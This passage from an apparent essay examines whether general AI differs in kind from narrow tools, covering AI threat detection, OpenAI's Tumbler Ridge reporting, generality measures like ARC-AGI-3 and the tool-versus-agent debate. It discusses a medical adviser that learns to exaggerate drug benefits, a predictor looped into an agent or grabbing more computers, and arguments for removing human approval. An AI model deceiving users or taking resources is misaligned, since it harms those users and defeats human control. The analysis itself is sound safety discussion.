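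One example is harder to excuse because GPT-4's account of the facts changed with the question. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of such mistakes, includes the example. GPT-4 reported no crime in a video of a visitor waiting at a door, and described the person as "checking or reading some papers". When the researchers instead asked whether to call the police, GPT-4 described the papers as "what looks like someone else's mail" and recommended calling.

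All three models are long out of date, and newer ones understand images much better. The study also didn't test how often people would have called the police about the same videos, though the researchers doubted it would be as often as Gemini or Claude recommended it. Still, false alarms at these rates would make a system unusable. A household with ten innocent visitors a week might get four recommendations to call the police, although ordinary visitors probably look less suspicious than the ones people post online.

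More recent tests mostly concern crimes that are already visible. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025), a model watches a clip and chooses from 14 categories, such as fighting, robbery, shoplifting and normal activity. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) also tests timing. In its "Crime Alert" task, a model must output "Warning" once, at the earliest moment when criminal or suspicious behaviour becomes identifiable, which in one example is six seconds into the video. *VESSI* (2026), which compares four models as aids to surveillance and investigation, describes high-stakes uses of this kind as underexplored.

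A model could get full marks on the Crime Alert task and still be unable to read intent. The correct answer depends on what the camera has shown by the sixth second, so a model that guessed the robber's plan as he walked in would answer too early. The design is sensible, because the people who write the answers can't see intentions either.

### The account that OpenAI closed

A conversation can reveal much more about a person than a video, and in one recent case people judged a threat from what someone had typed. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

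O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it. They banned the user for breaking the rules on violence but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the company's standard for contacting the police. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also cautious because police who turn up unannounced can distress a young person and their family.

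The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also relays the Journal's reporting, adds that some employees took the messages as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to report them. The company's leaders decided against it. After the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, the German broadcaster DW reported.

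The decision was probably harder than it looks in hindsight. The employees also discussed a teenager in Texas who, according to Mint, had role-played shooting his teachers and classmates, and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI didn't report him either, and employees knew of no violence he had committed since. On this description, the evidence against him was at least as frightening as the evidence against the Tumbler Ridge attacker, so anyone who had tried to predict which of the two would kill people might well have chosen the wrong one.

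Other people had information that OpenAI's reviewers lacked. Castanet reports that the police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and that she had made a simulation of a shopping mall massacre on the gaming platform Roblox. She also had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police named her. Someone who knew all of this might have been much more worried. A report might still not have prevented the attack, since the police already knew about the household.

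CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) reports that the government of British Columbia, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI, and that the police investigation was still open in September 2026. The lawsuits or the investigation may produce more evidence about what the reviewers saw.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. In her letter, O'Leary wrote that the company would now report the account it had banned in June 2025. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure:

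1. Automated systems, including language models that reason about the text, flag conversations and accounts.
2. Trained staff read the flagged messages in context, along with the user's other activity.
3. If a case looks serious, staff investigate further and assess the risk against a set of criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. If the risk seems imminent and credible, OpenAI tells the police. The user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon or a time.

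OpenAI used to make roughly 15 to 30 reports to law enforcement a year, according to Mint, but it made more than 200 between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is at least 26 times the earlier rate. OpenAI said the reports were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it didn't say how many had led to arrests or how many were false alarms. Without those figures, we can't tell whether its judgement has improved or whether it is just reporting more people.

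In one case that OpenAI cited, a report led Brazilian police to arrest a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, they couldn't tell what he was responding to, and a message such as "Yes, I'd do it tonight" could be a confession or part of a story, depending on the question.

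### Misreading a scene and lacking the evidence

A system can misjudge a threat by misunderstanding the available evidence. GPT-4 did this when it mistook a visitor's papers for stolen mail, as did the gun detector that took a packet of crisps for a weapon. Wider knowledge, better vision or more careful reasoning can correct such mistakes.

A judge can also understand everything correctly and still be wrong, because the evidence doesn't settle what the person will do. Suppose 200 people have exactly the same record, and 80 of them will attack someone. Any judge who relies on the record, however intelligent, has no way to tell them apart. Calling them all harmless is wrong 80 times, and calling them all dangerous is wrong 120 times. In general,

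lowest possible error rate = the average, over everyone judged, of the smaller of p and 1 − p

where p is the chance that a person with that evidence will be violent. In this example p is 0.4 for everyone, so no judge can get below 40%. The formula treats a missed attacker and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are, but any other way of counting them also has a minimum.

More evidence can lower this limit. For example, a good question might split the 200 people into two groups of 100, the first with 5 future attackers and the second with 75. A judge who calls everyone in the first group harmless and everyone in the second dangerous will make 5 + 25 = 30 mistakes instead of 80. General intelligence can help the judge work out what to ask and understand the reply, but the judge still has to ask the question.

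People's poor results don't show how accurate judgements of threat could be, since people may be overlooking something. An expression that lasts a fraction of a second is hard for an officer to catch, but software could find it by checking video frame by frame. GAO reported in 2013 that researchers were developing systems to combine such expressions with body movements and stress in the voice. A machine far more intelligent than we are might also find patterns in a criminal record that psychiatrists have missed. However, many different tools for predicting violence have reached similar accuracy, which suggests that the usual records contain little more that would help.

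Some of the missing evidence doesn't exist yet. A man might hit someone next month because of a quarrel that hasn't started, after drinking he hasn't planned, or he might calm down because a friend happens to ring. A system could estimate how likely these events are, but it couldn't detect a decision he hasn't made.

Of the four tasks that a security system might attempt, general intelligence would therefore help most with recognising aggressive behaviour. The camera often records enough for a person who knows how friends play to tell a fight from a game. General intelligence would also help somewhat with reading intent, particularly if the system can ask questions. It would help much less with predicting violence months ahead.

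### How reliable is reliable enough?

Whether the necessity argument succeeds depends on what "reliably" means.

If "reliably" means finding nearly every future attacker while accusing almost nobody else, no person or machine is known to do it. The claim that every known system meeting this standard has general intelligence is then true, but only because there are no such systems. Anything else said about all of them would be true for the same reason, so the claim doesn't show how strong AI differs from a narrow tool.

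"Reliably" could instead mean as well as a competent professional with the same evidence. The argument then looks false for long-term predictions of violence, because a fixed formula does about as well as structured professional judgement once someone has filled in the form. It is more plausible for judging what is happening in a scene. A person knows that brothers wrestle and that someone in a hooded coat on a wet night is probably cold, and nobody could list all such facts for a narrow detector.

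Even there, the task may need breadth rather than strong AI. Understanding why a visitor is holding papers takes ordinary knowledge of visitors, not the ability to prove theorems or run a company. The models in the doorbell study had much of this knowledge and still judged badly, so breadth alone isn't enough. A fair test would show the same videos, including many harmless but odd-looking scenes, to a specialised detector, a current general model and a group of people. If the general model and the people missed far fewer threats than the detector at the same rate of false alarms, that would be good evidence that context matters as much as the argument assumes.

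A third possibility is that "reliably" means well enough for the action that follows. By this standard, a narrow system can be adequate if its warnings lead only to a quick check by someone who can talk to the person, while a generally intelligent system could be inadequate for uses such as deciding by itself whom to lock up.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics, however accurate the predictions are. The law's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. It cites the presumption of innocence and says that people should always be judged on their actual behaviour. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess whether someone was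 involved in a crime, when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. A company couldn't avoid the ban by showing that its profiling program had general intelligence.

The threat example therefore supports a weaker claim than its defenders want. Wide knowledge of human life should help a system avoid misjudging people who only look dangerous, and dangerous people who look ordinary until someone notices what they are doing. A broad system that saw a man with a baseball bat at a station might notice his team shirt, check that there was a game that afternoon, and ask him who was playing. It would probably frighten far fewer innocent passengers than a system that recognised only the bat, but neither could predict with any confidence whether he would hit his brother next month.

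## Is generality a matter of degree or of kind?

A system that recognises baseball bats, team shirts and friendly wrestling is broader than one that recognises only bats. If engineers can keep adding such abilities, strong AI might be just a very broad tool. It would be different in kind if, at some point, a system became able to deal with almost anything. Finding out which is true requires a measure of generality, and researchers have proposed several.

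### Adding up scores across environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence. They consider an agent, which is anything that chooses actions, including a person or a chatbot. Its environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results may learn to guess zero or two instead.

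The agent's intelligence is its total score across all environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence".
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ, from 0 to 1.
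- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

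Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A narrow agent gets a perfect score in the simplest and zero in the others, while a broad agent scores 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Narrow agent earns | Broad agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The broad agent is slightly ahead, but if it earned 0.55 in each environment instead of 0.6, its total would be 0.48 and it would fall behind. The measure scores both agents on the same scale and gives no extra credit for earning something in every environment, so it makes generality a matter of degree. But the formula guarantees that result, so it isn't evidence about how real systems develop.

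If we reverse the weights, so that A counts for 1/8 and C for 1/2, the narrow agent's total falls to 0.125 while the broad agent's stays at 0.525, even though neither agent has changed. The gap between their scores, and sometimes which agent is ahead, depends on how we weight the environments.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to its score. Legg and Hutter expect a much simpler program to score higher. That program keeps a table of which action has led to the best rewards after each observation, and usually repeats that action. It would play chess very badly, but it could learn simple patterns in a great many environments.

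The weights may favour simple environments too much. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those of 100 bits or less. A hundred bits is about 12 letters of text, which is too little to describe a nurse's job. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula.

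The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer could run, some choice of machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as an agent makes the same moves as the chosen agent, but gives no further reward after any other move. If the machine has a very short program for that environment, the environment gets nearly all the weight. Even an agent that does nothing can then score close to the maximum. Such machines are contrived, but nobody has found an agreed way to choose a natural one.

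No one can calculate the measure exactly either, since no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) developed a way to estimate it by testing agents on a random sample of programs.

### Learning new skills efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure in 2019. A program may do a task well because its builders know a lot about the task, or because they have trained it on millions of examples. Chollet calls this skill. Intelligence, in his view, is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details,

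efficiency = difficulty of the new skill / (relevant knowledge at the start + practice)

By this standard, a Korean speaker who learns Portuguese in a year may be a more efficient learner than a Spanish speaker who takes nine months, because Spanish provides a head start.

Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's current test, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games use no language and require only basic ideas, such as what an object is. ARC Prize tried them on about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions needed to complete each level as its human baseline. People could solve all the games, but leading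 AI models scored 0.26% when ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March.

A high score doesn't always show that a system has learned anything. In April, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a score of 95.3% on the public demonstration games for a system whose developers had built as much human intelligence as possible into the software around the model. The developers had done much of the learning themselves. ARC Prize uses unpublished games for its main results.

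In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on those games with the standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second set-up seems a fairer comparison with people, who can remember their thoughts between moves. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard set-up.

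When its reasoning was kept, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were and which moves to make in what order. This looks much more like learning the rules than trying moves until something works.

The comparison leaves out some of what Chollet's definition requires. It counts the actions a model takes in a game, but not any practice on similar games during training. It also doesn't count energy. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while Astra's best run cost about $19,000.

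Other models have since caught up. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same table gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, so at least OpenAI's figures seem to come from the more favourable set-up. When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a full score would not prove that a system was AGI. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike raising a child or running a café.

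### Do AI models' abilities rise together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He suggested that a single "general intelligence", or g, contributed to all their scores. If AI models' abilities also rise together, generality might be one underlying quantity that systems have to different degrees.

AI models' scores on different tests rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 tests. The median correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. For tests of different types the median was 0.68, nearly as high as the 0.79 for tests of the same type. A model's rank in coding is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in other subjects.

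Researchers use factor analysis and related methods to find out how much of the variation in scores a single number per model can account for. If every pair of n tests had the same correlation r, the share would be

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With five unrelated tests, r is 0 and the share is only 20%. With an average correlation of 0.71, it is 77%.

Several studies have found that one factor accounts for most of the variation in language models' test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a share of 75% across 156 models and ten tests. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found 65.6%, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% across 19 models and five tests. In humans, the general factor, g, usually accounts for 40% to 60%.

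Progress over time explains part of this. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, so comparing models of different ages inflates the correlations, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns. When Krakauer subtracted the general improvement over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high, so progress isn't the whole explanation.

Studies differ on whether there are other factors. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and others found three factors in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second factor of borderline significance. Models that score high on it are good at tasks requiring a series of actions but bad at vision and perhaps at maths.

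Krakauer argues that models have been specialising in ways the general factor doesn't capture. One factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among seven models released in the year or so to March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. This fits the idea that companies had begun to build different sorts of model, though the samples are tiny. Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks, because removing a factor that weights all five tests about equally is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on others, and with five tests this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

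Even a strong general factor doesn't show that models contain a single thing called general intelligence. Roads, hospitals and universities are different things, but rich countries tend to have better ones than poor countries because money helps with all three. Similarly, a company that spends more on computing power and training text will tend to get a model that is better at many unrelated tasks.

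The studies also compared language models with one another. They didn't include the chess engine Stockfish or the protein program AlphaFold, each of which would have had the top score on one test and almost nothing on the rest. Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model may score low on its general index despite being very capable in its own field. We can therefore learn from the general factor how broad systems differ from one another, but hardly anything about how they differ from narrow ones.

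### Intelligence without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that intelligence has no single scale. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. But there are countless possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort and weigh them, so equally reasonable formulas could give the same system very different scores. The usual lists of tasks also favor people, because people choose tasks they care about. We rarely test whether someone can detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their head.

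They call AI's intelligence "strange" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours. They expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at things that any person can do. For example, an image classifier that is usually very accurate may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. In their view, this doesn't prove that the system lacks intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people do. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI system can do the other things that high-scoring people usually can. They conclude that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general".

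The single-factor evidence answers part of this argument. Reducing many abilities to one number loses the most information when the abilities are only weakly correlated, and among language models they are strongly correlated. One number is therefore a reasonable summary of how two models compare, but a much worse summary of how a model compares with a person. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts people and models on one scale, but describes this as hard to defend because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. It then tries four scales instead. Someone deciding whether a model could replace a bookkeeper needs to compare a model with a person, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning is a good one for that purpose.

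Some comparisons need no weights. In the example with three environments, an agent that earned 1, 0.6 and 0.6 would beat both the narrow agent and the broad one, whatever positive weights we used. Similarly, a machine that was at least as good as people at everything people do would reach the human level on any weighting of those tasks. But this works only when the list of tasks or environments is limited. Leike and Hutter also proved that if we include every environment a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else.

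People aren't fully general either. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, repeats a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. The child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A simple neural network that treats all its inputs alike would learn as well from scrambled pictures as from normal ones. Yampolskiy reserves "AGI" for a system that could learn anything that can be learned, which excludes humans. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, draws the milder conclusion that general intelligence is "a spectrum".

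### Levels, percentages and pass marks

Most definitions of AGI cover only tasks that people do, which avoids the problem of weighing every possible task. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who define generality relative to a chosen standard, grade skill in five levels: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system matches at least the median skilled adult, an expert one the 90th percentile and a virtuoso one the 99th. They apply the levels separately to narrow and general systems, so in 2023 they rated AlphaGo a virtuoso narrow system and ChatGPT an emerging general one.

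Unlike the levels of skill, the boundary between narrow and general systems isn't defined by numbers. A general system has to handle "a wide range" of mental tasks, including learning new skills, and someone has to judge how wide that range must be.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into a fixed list of ten abilities, such as mathematics, reading and writing, and several kinds of memory, drawing on a theory that psychologists use for human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, although both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

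An average can hide a gap like that. A system with full marks for nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, but it would be like an employee who forgot each day's work overnight. If a job needs all ten abilities, the tenth makes far more difference than the ninth. Steady progress through the list could therefore abruptly change which jobs a system can do.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks, and AGI Society reports that they would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. It also reports that researchers have no generally accepted test. A pass mark like this is useful for settling bets, but it would be odd to call a system that can do eight of the tasks different in kind from one that can do seven.

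### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that some abilities, including simple arithmetic, were almost absent from smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. They called these abilities "emergent". This looked like a possible threshold beyond which a model could do things that smaller models couldn't do at all.

A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the abruptness usually came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10:

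| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model's arithmetic improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the sudden rises largely disappeared. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image models by choosing strict scoring methods.

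All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A bank can't use a program that gets nine digits of a balance right and the tenth wrong, so for the bank, the program does go from useless to useful in a short time. Some jumps may also remain when scores give partial credit. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues used such scores and found that performance on certain tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model became good enough at predicting text.

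The size of any jump in ability is also hard to judge. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that ability, unlike length or weight, has no natural unit. Someone who gets six maths questions out of ten right isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. A chess-style rating system treats an increase in the chance of winning from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 73% to 88%, but nothing shows that these are equal gains in ability. The same progress can therefore look smooth on one scale and steep on another.

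Changing how a model is run can also make its score jump. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from the 7.8% ARC Prize had measured to 38.3% by keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. Someone who saw only the two scores might think OpenAI had released a much more intelligent model.

### What a difference of kind would look like

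One steep curve is poor evidence of a difference in kind, since plotting it on a different scale can flatten it. A gap that appeared on many unrelated tests would be much better evidence. Under any reasonable scoring method, systems would fall into two groups with few in between, even though engineers were building systems of every size. A system that scored in the upper group on one test would also do so on the others.

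Scores on ARC-AGI-3 do show a gap. Of the 19 models listed in ARC Prize's table between July and November 2026, ten scored about 10% or less, six scored above 96%, and only three were in between. ARC Prize describes a similar pattern within the games, where a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it has worked out the rules.

However, the gap disappears on ARC-AGI-2, a closely related test that asks for the rule behind a set of coloured grids. The same 19 models score from 53% to 96% on it, with no more than six points between one model and the next. GPT-5.6, which scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Astra did almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 and on very hard mathematics, but much worse on some other tests. AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can use a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last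 Exam. These scores suggest that models cross different thresholds at different times, and I know of no set of tests on which they all cross together.

A difference of kind might also show up inside a system, as a switch from one method to another. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI described such a switch in small neural networks trained on sums in which the numbers wrap round, like the hours on a clock. The networks first memorised the examples and got most new sums wrong. Much later in training, they began to get the new sums right. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network of this kind and found that it had learned a general method for the sums, which had been forming gradually before the scores jumped. The network had replaced something like a lookup table with a real calculation by degrees, but it remained completely narrow.

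Language models go through a change that affects a much wider range of tasks. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that, early in training, models quite suddenly develop parts that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Aunt Bertha", the model becomes more likely to write "Bertha" after the next "Aunt". At about the same point, models become much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next, which helps with almost any text. But even models with only two layers go through this change, and they are still very bad at most of what people would ask them to do.

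## Does the difference lie in acting rather than answering?

Tests of breadth haven't revealed a clear boundary between narrow tools and strong AI, but the boundary between answering and acting may be clearer. A driver can ignore a route planner that recommends a flooded road, while a self-driving car might drive into the water. If a general intelligence had to be an agent, it would differ from a tool in what it did as well as in what it knew. People who worry about AI safety have argued since at least 2011 about whether a general intelligence could remain a tool.

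### A general intelligence like Google Maps

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records a debate between Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. They disagreed about the value of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that wanted to make sure AGI would be friendly to people. Karnofsky asked why a machine that could calculate the consequences of different actions shouldn't simply report them. In an email three days later, he described such a machine with a two-line program, roughly:

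prediction = predict(data, possible action)
print prediction

The "predict" function would use a method as good as people's, but with better hardware and more data. Karnofsky thought this would be an AGI, although it would only print its output. He compared it to Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the user ask for a different one, but doesn't drive the car.

Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program:

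1. Ask the predictor what data to send over the internet to best achieve a certain goal.
2. Send it.
3. Go back to step 1.

Tallinn's example of a goal was to remove as much oxygen as possible from the atmosphere. The master program and the predictor together form an agent, and the master program needs no intelligence of its own because the predictor supplies it.

Karnofsky accepted that this would probably work, but doubted that sensible people would do it. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He was right that it was not easy, but Waymo and others wanted to do it enough to spend years building cars that follow their own software's routes.

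Karnofsky was more worried about people who might carry out the machine's suggestions themselves. A predictor that could explain how to build a superweapon would be extremely dangerous even if all it did was print text. Whether a system answers or acts therefore doesn't determine whether it is safe.

Tallinn also suspected that Karnofsky's machine was either narrow or a potential agent. If it couldn't write programs or predict people as well as humans do, it might be safe only because it lacked those abilities. If it could, someone might ask it for a better version of itself and run the result. Karnofsky answered that even a very intelligent machine might struggle to improve on the human method of prediction, which evolution had developed through millions of years of trial and error. Tallinn replied that evolution had worked with unsuitable materials and had selected for the survival of genes,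 so there was probably plenty left to improve.

Tallinn also wasn't sure that the predictor would be harmless by itself. It might try to take over more computers to work on a very hard mathematical question. Karnofsky saw no reason why it would, since people can imagine an action without performing it and computers already do complex calculations without interfering in the world. His answer is good if the program has fixed data and hardware, but weaker if the builders let it fetch whatever it needs.

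Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that three things would all be true of the first AGI: it would be a planner like Google Maps, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his view but might be close enough. If the three were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.7% for the combination to reach 99%. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%.

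### Reporting a plan or carrying it out

The following year, Karnofsky made the distinction more precise in a long critique of the institute, part of which appears in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would do best by some measure, given the available data. The tool then displays that action with its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. A programmer who can separate the two steps can therefore choose which kind of system to build.

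Karnofsky thought a tool should be the "default picture" of AGI, because nearly all software could run as one. IBM's Watson, for example, could display its best answers and their scores without pressing the buzzer. He had heard the objection that competing teams would build agents to gain power quickly, and replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore the institute's theories of friendliness, so the way to stop them was through security measures.

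Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, disputed the claim about ordinary software. A car's stability control brakes individual wheels without waiting for the driver's approval, and a computer moves data around its memory without anyone's permission. People just notice programs that make suggestions more, because they have to read the suggestions.

Yudkowsky also thought making suggestions was much harder than it sounded. Karnofsky's fuller version of the program scored every possible action. Even Deep Blue couldn't do that in chess, and most practical problems offer far more options. The program therefore has to select which plans to evaluate, and the shortcuts it uses to select them affect what it recommends.

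The program then has to explain the plan. Deep Blue chose a move by comparing millions or billions of positions, far too many for anyone to read. An explanation has to leave most of this out, and the designers must tell the program what to keep. Suppose they reward a medical advice program whenever its patients recover. It might learn to exaggerate a drug's benefits, without any instruction to deceive, because patients who believe in a drug are more likely to take it regularly.

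The engineer Eric Drexler later suggested a way round this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He recommended judging advice by the results people would get if they followed it, rather than by the results they actually get. The medical adviser would then compare how patients do when they take each drug as directed, and would gain nothing by persuading them. This removes one incentive to manipulate people, but Drexler acknowledged that companies might still compete to offer the most appealing advice.

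### The case for agents

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools even if tools are possible. One reason is economic. If a person has to approve everything, the person soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of the original time that the person takes, and k is how many times faster the machine's share becomes. If the person takes half the time, the whole process can become at most twice as fast. If the person takes a tenth of the time and the machine becomes 100 times faster, the process becomes about nine times faster, but it would speed up much more without the person.

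People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, the humans once improved on the computer's choices. Gwern writes that by around 2007, human errors, including clicking on the wrong move, were deciding more and more games. But removing people is also risky. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, far faster than anyone could work out what was wrong.

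Drexler agreed that speed would favour agents in trading or missile defence, but thought the most important decisions did not require such speed. A company can spend an afternoon deciding whether to build a factory. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so its owners would gain little by giving up control. This argument is convincing for a factory, but less so for the thousands of small decisions about prices, suppliers and customers, which people don't have time to consider one by one and which may affect the company just as much.

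Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, which took it into positions found in none of those games. Similarly, a tool learning to control a robot arm from only a record of random movements might never see a successful grip, but an agent can try a movement, see that it came close, and try something similar.

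Gwern adds that an agent that has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose not to act. But an agent that can refrain from acting won't necessarily do so when people want it to.

Large language models are the best counterexample to the claim about learning. They learned from text that people had chosen, without taking any actions, and became far broader than AlphaGo, so breadth evidently doesn't require a system to act. But developers have since had these models learn by trial and error, which made them much better at reasoning. This is closer to what Gwern described, and it is how o3 learned to check its own programs.

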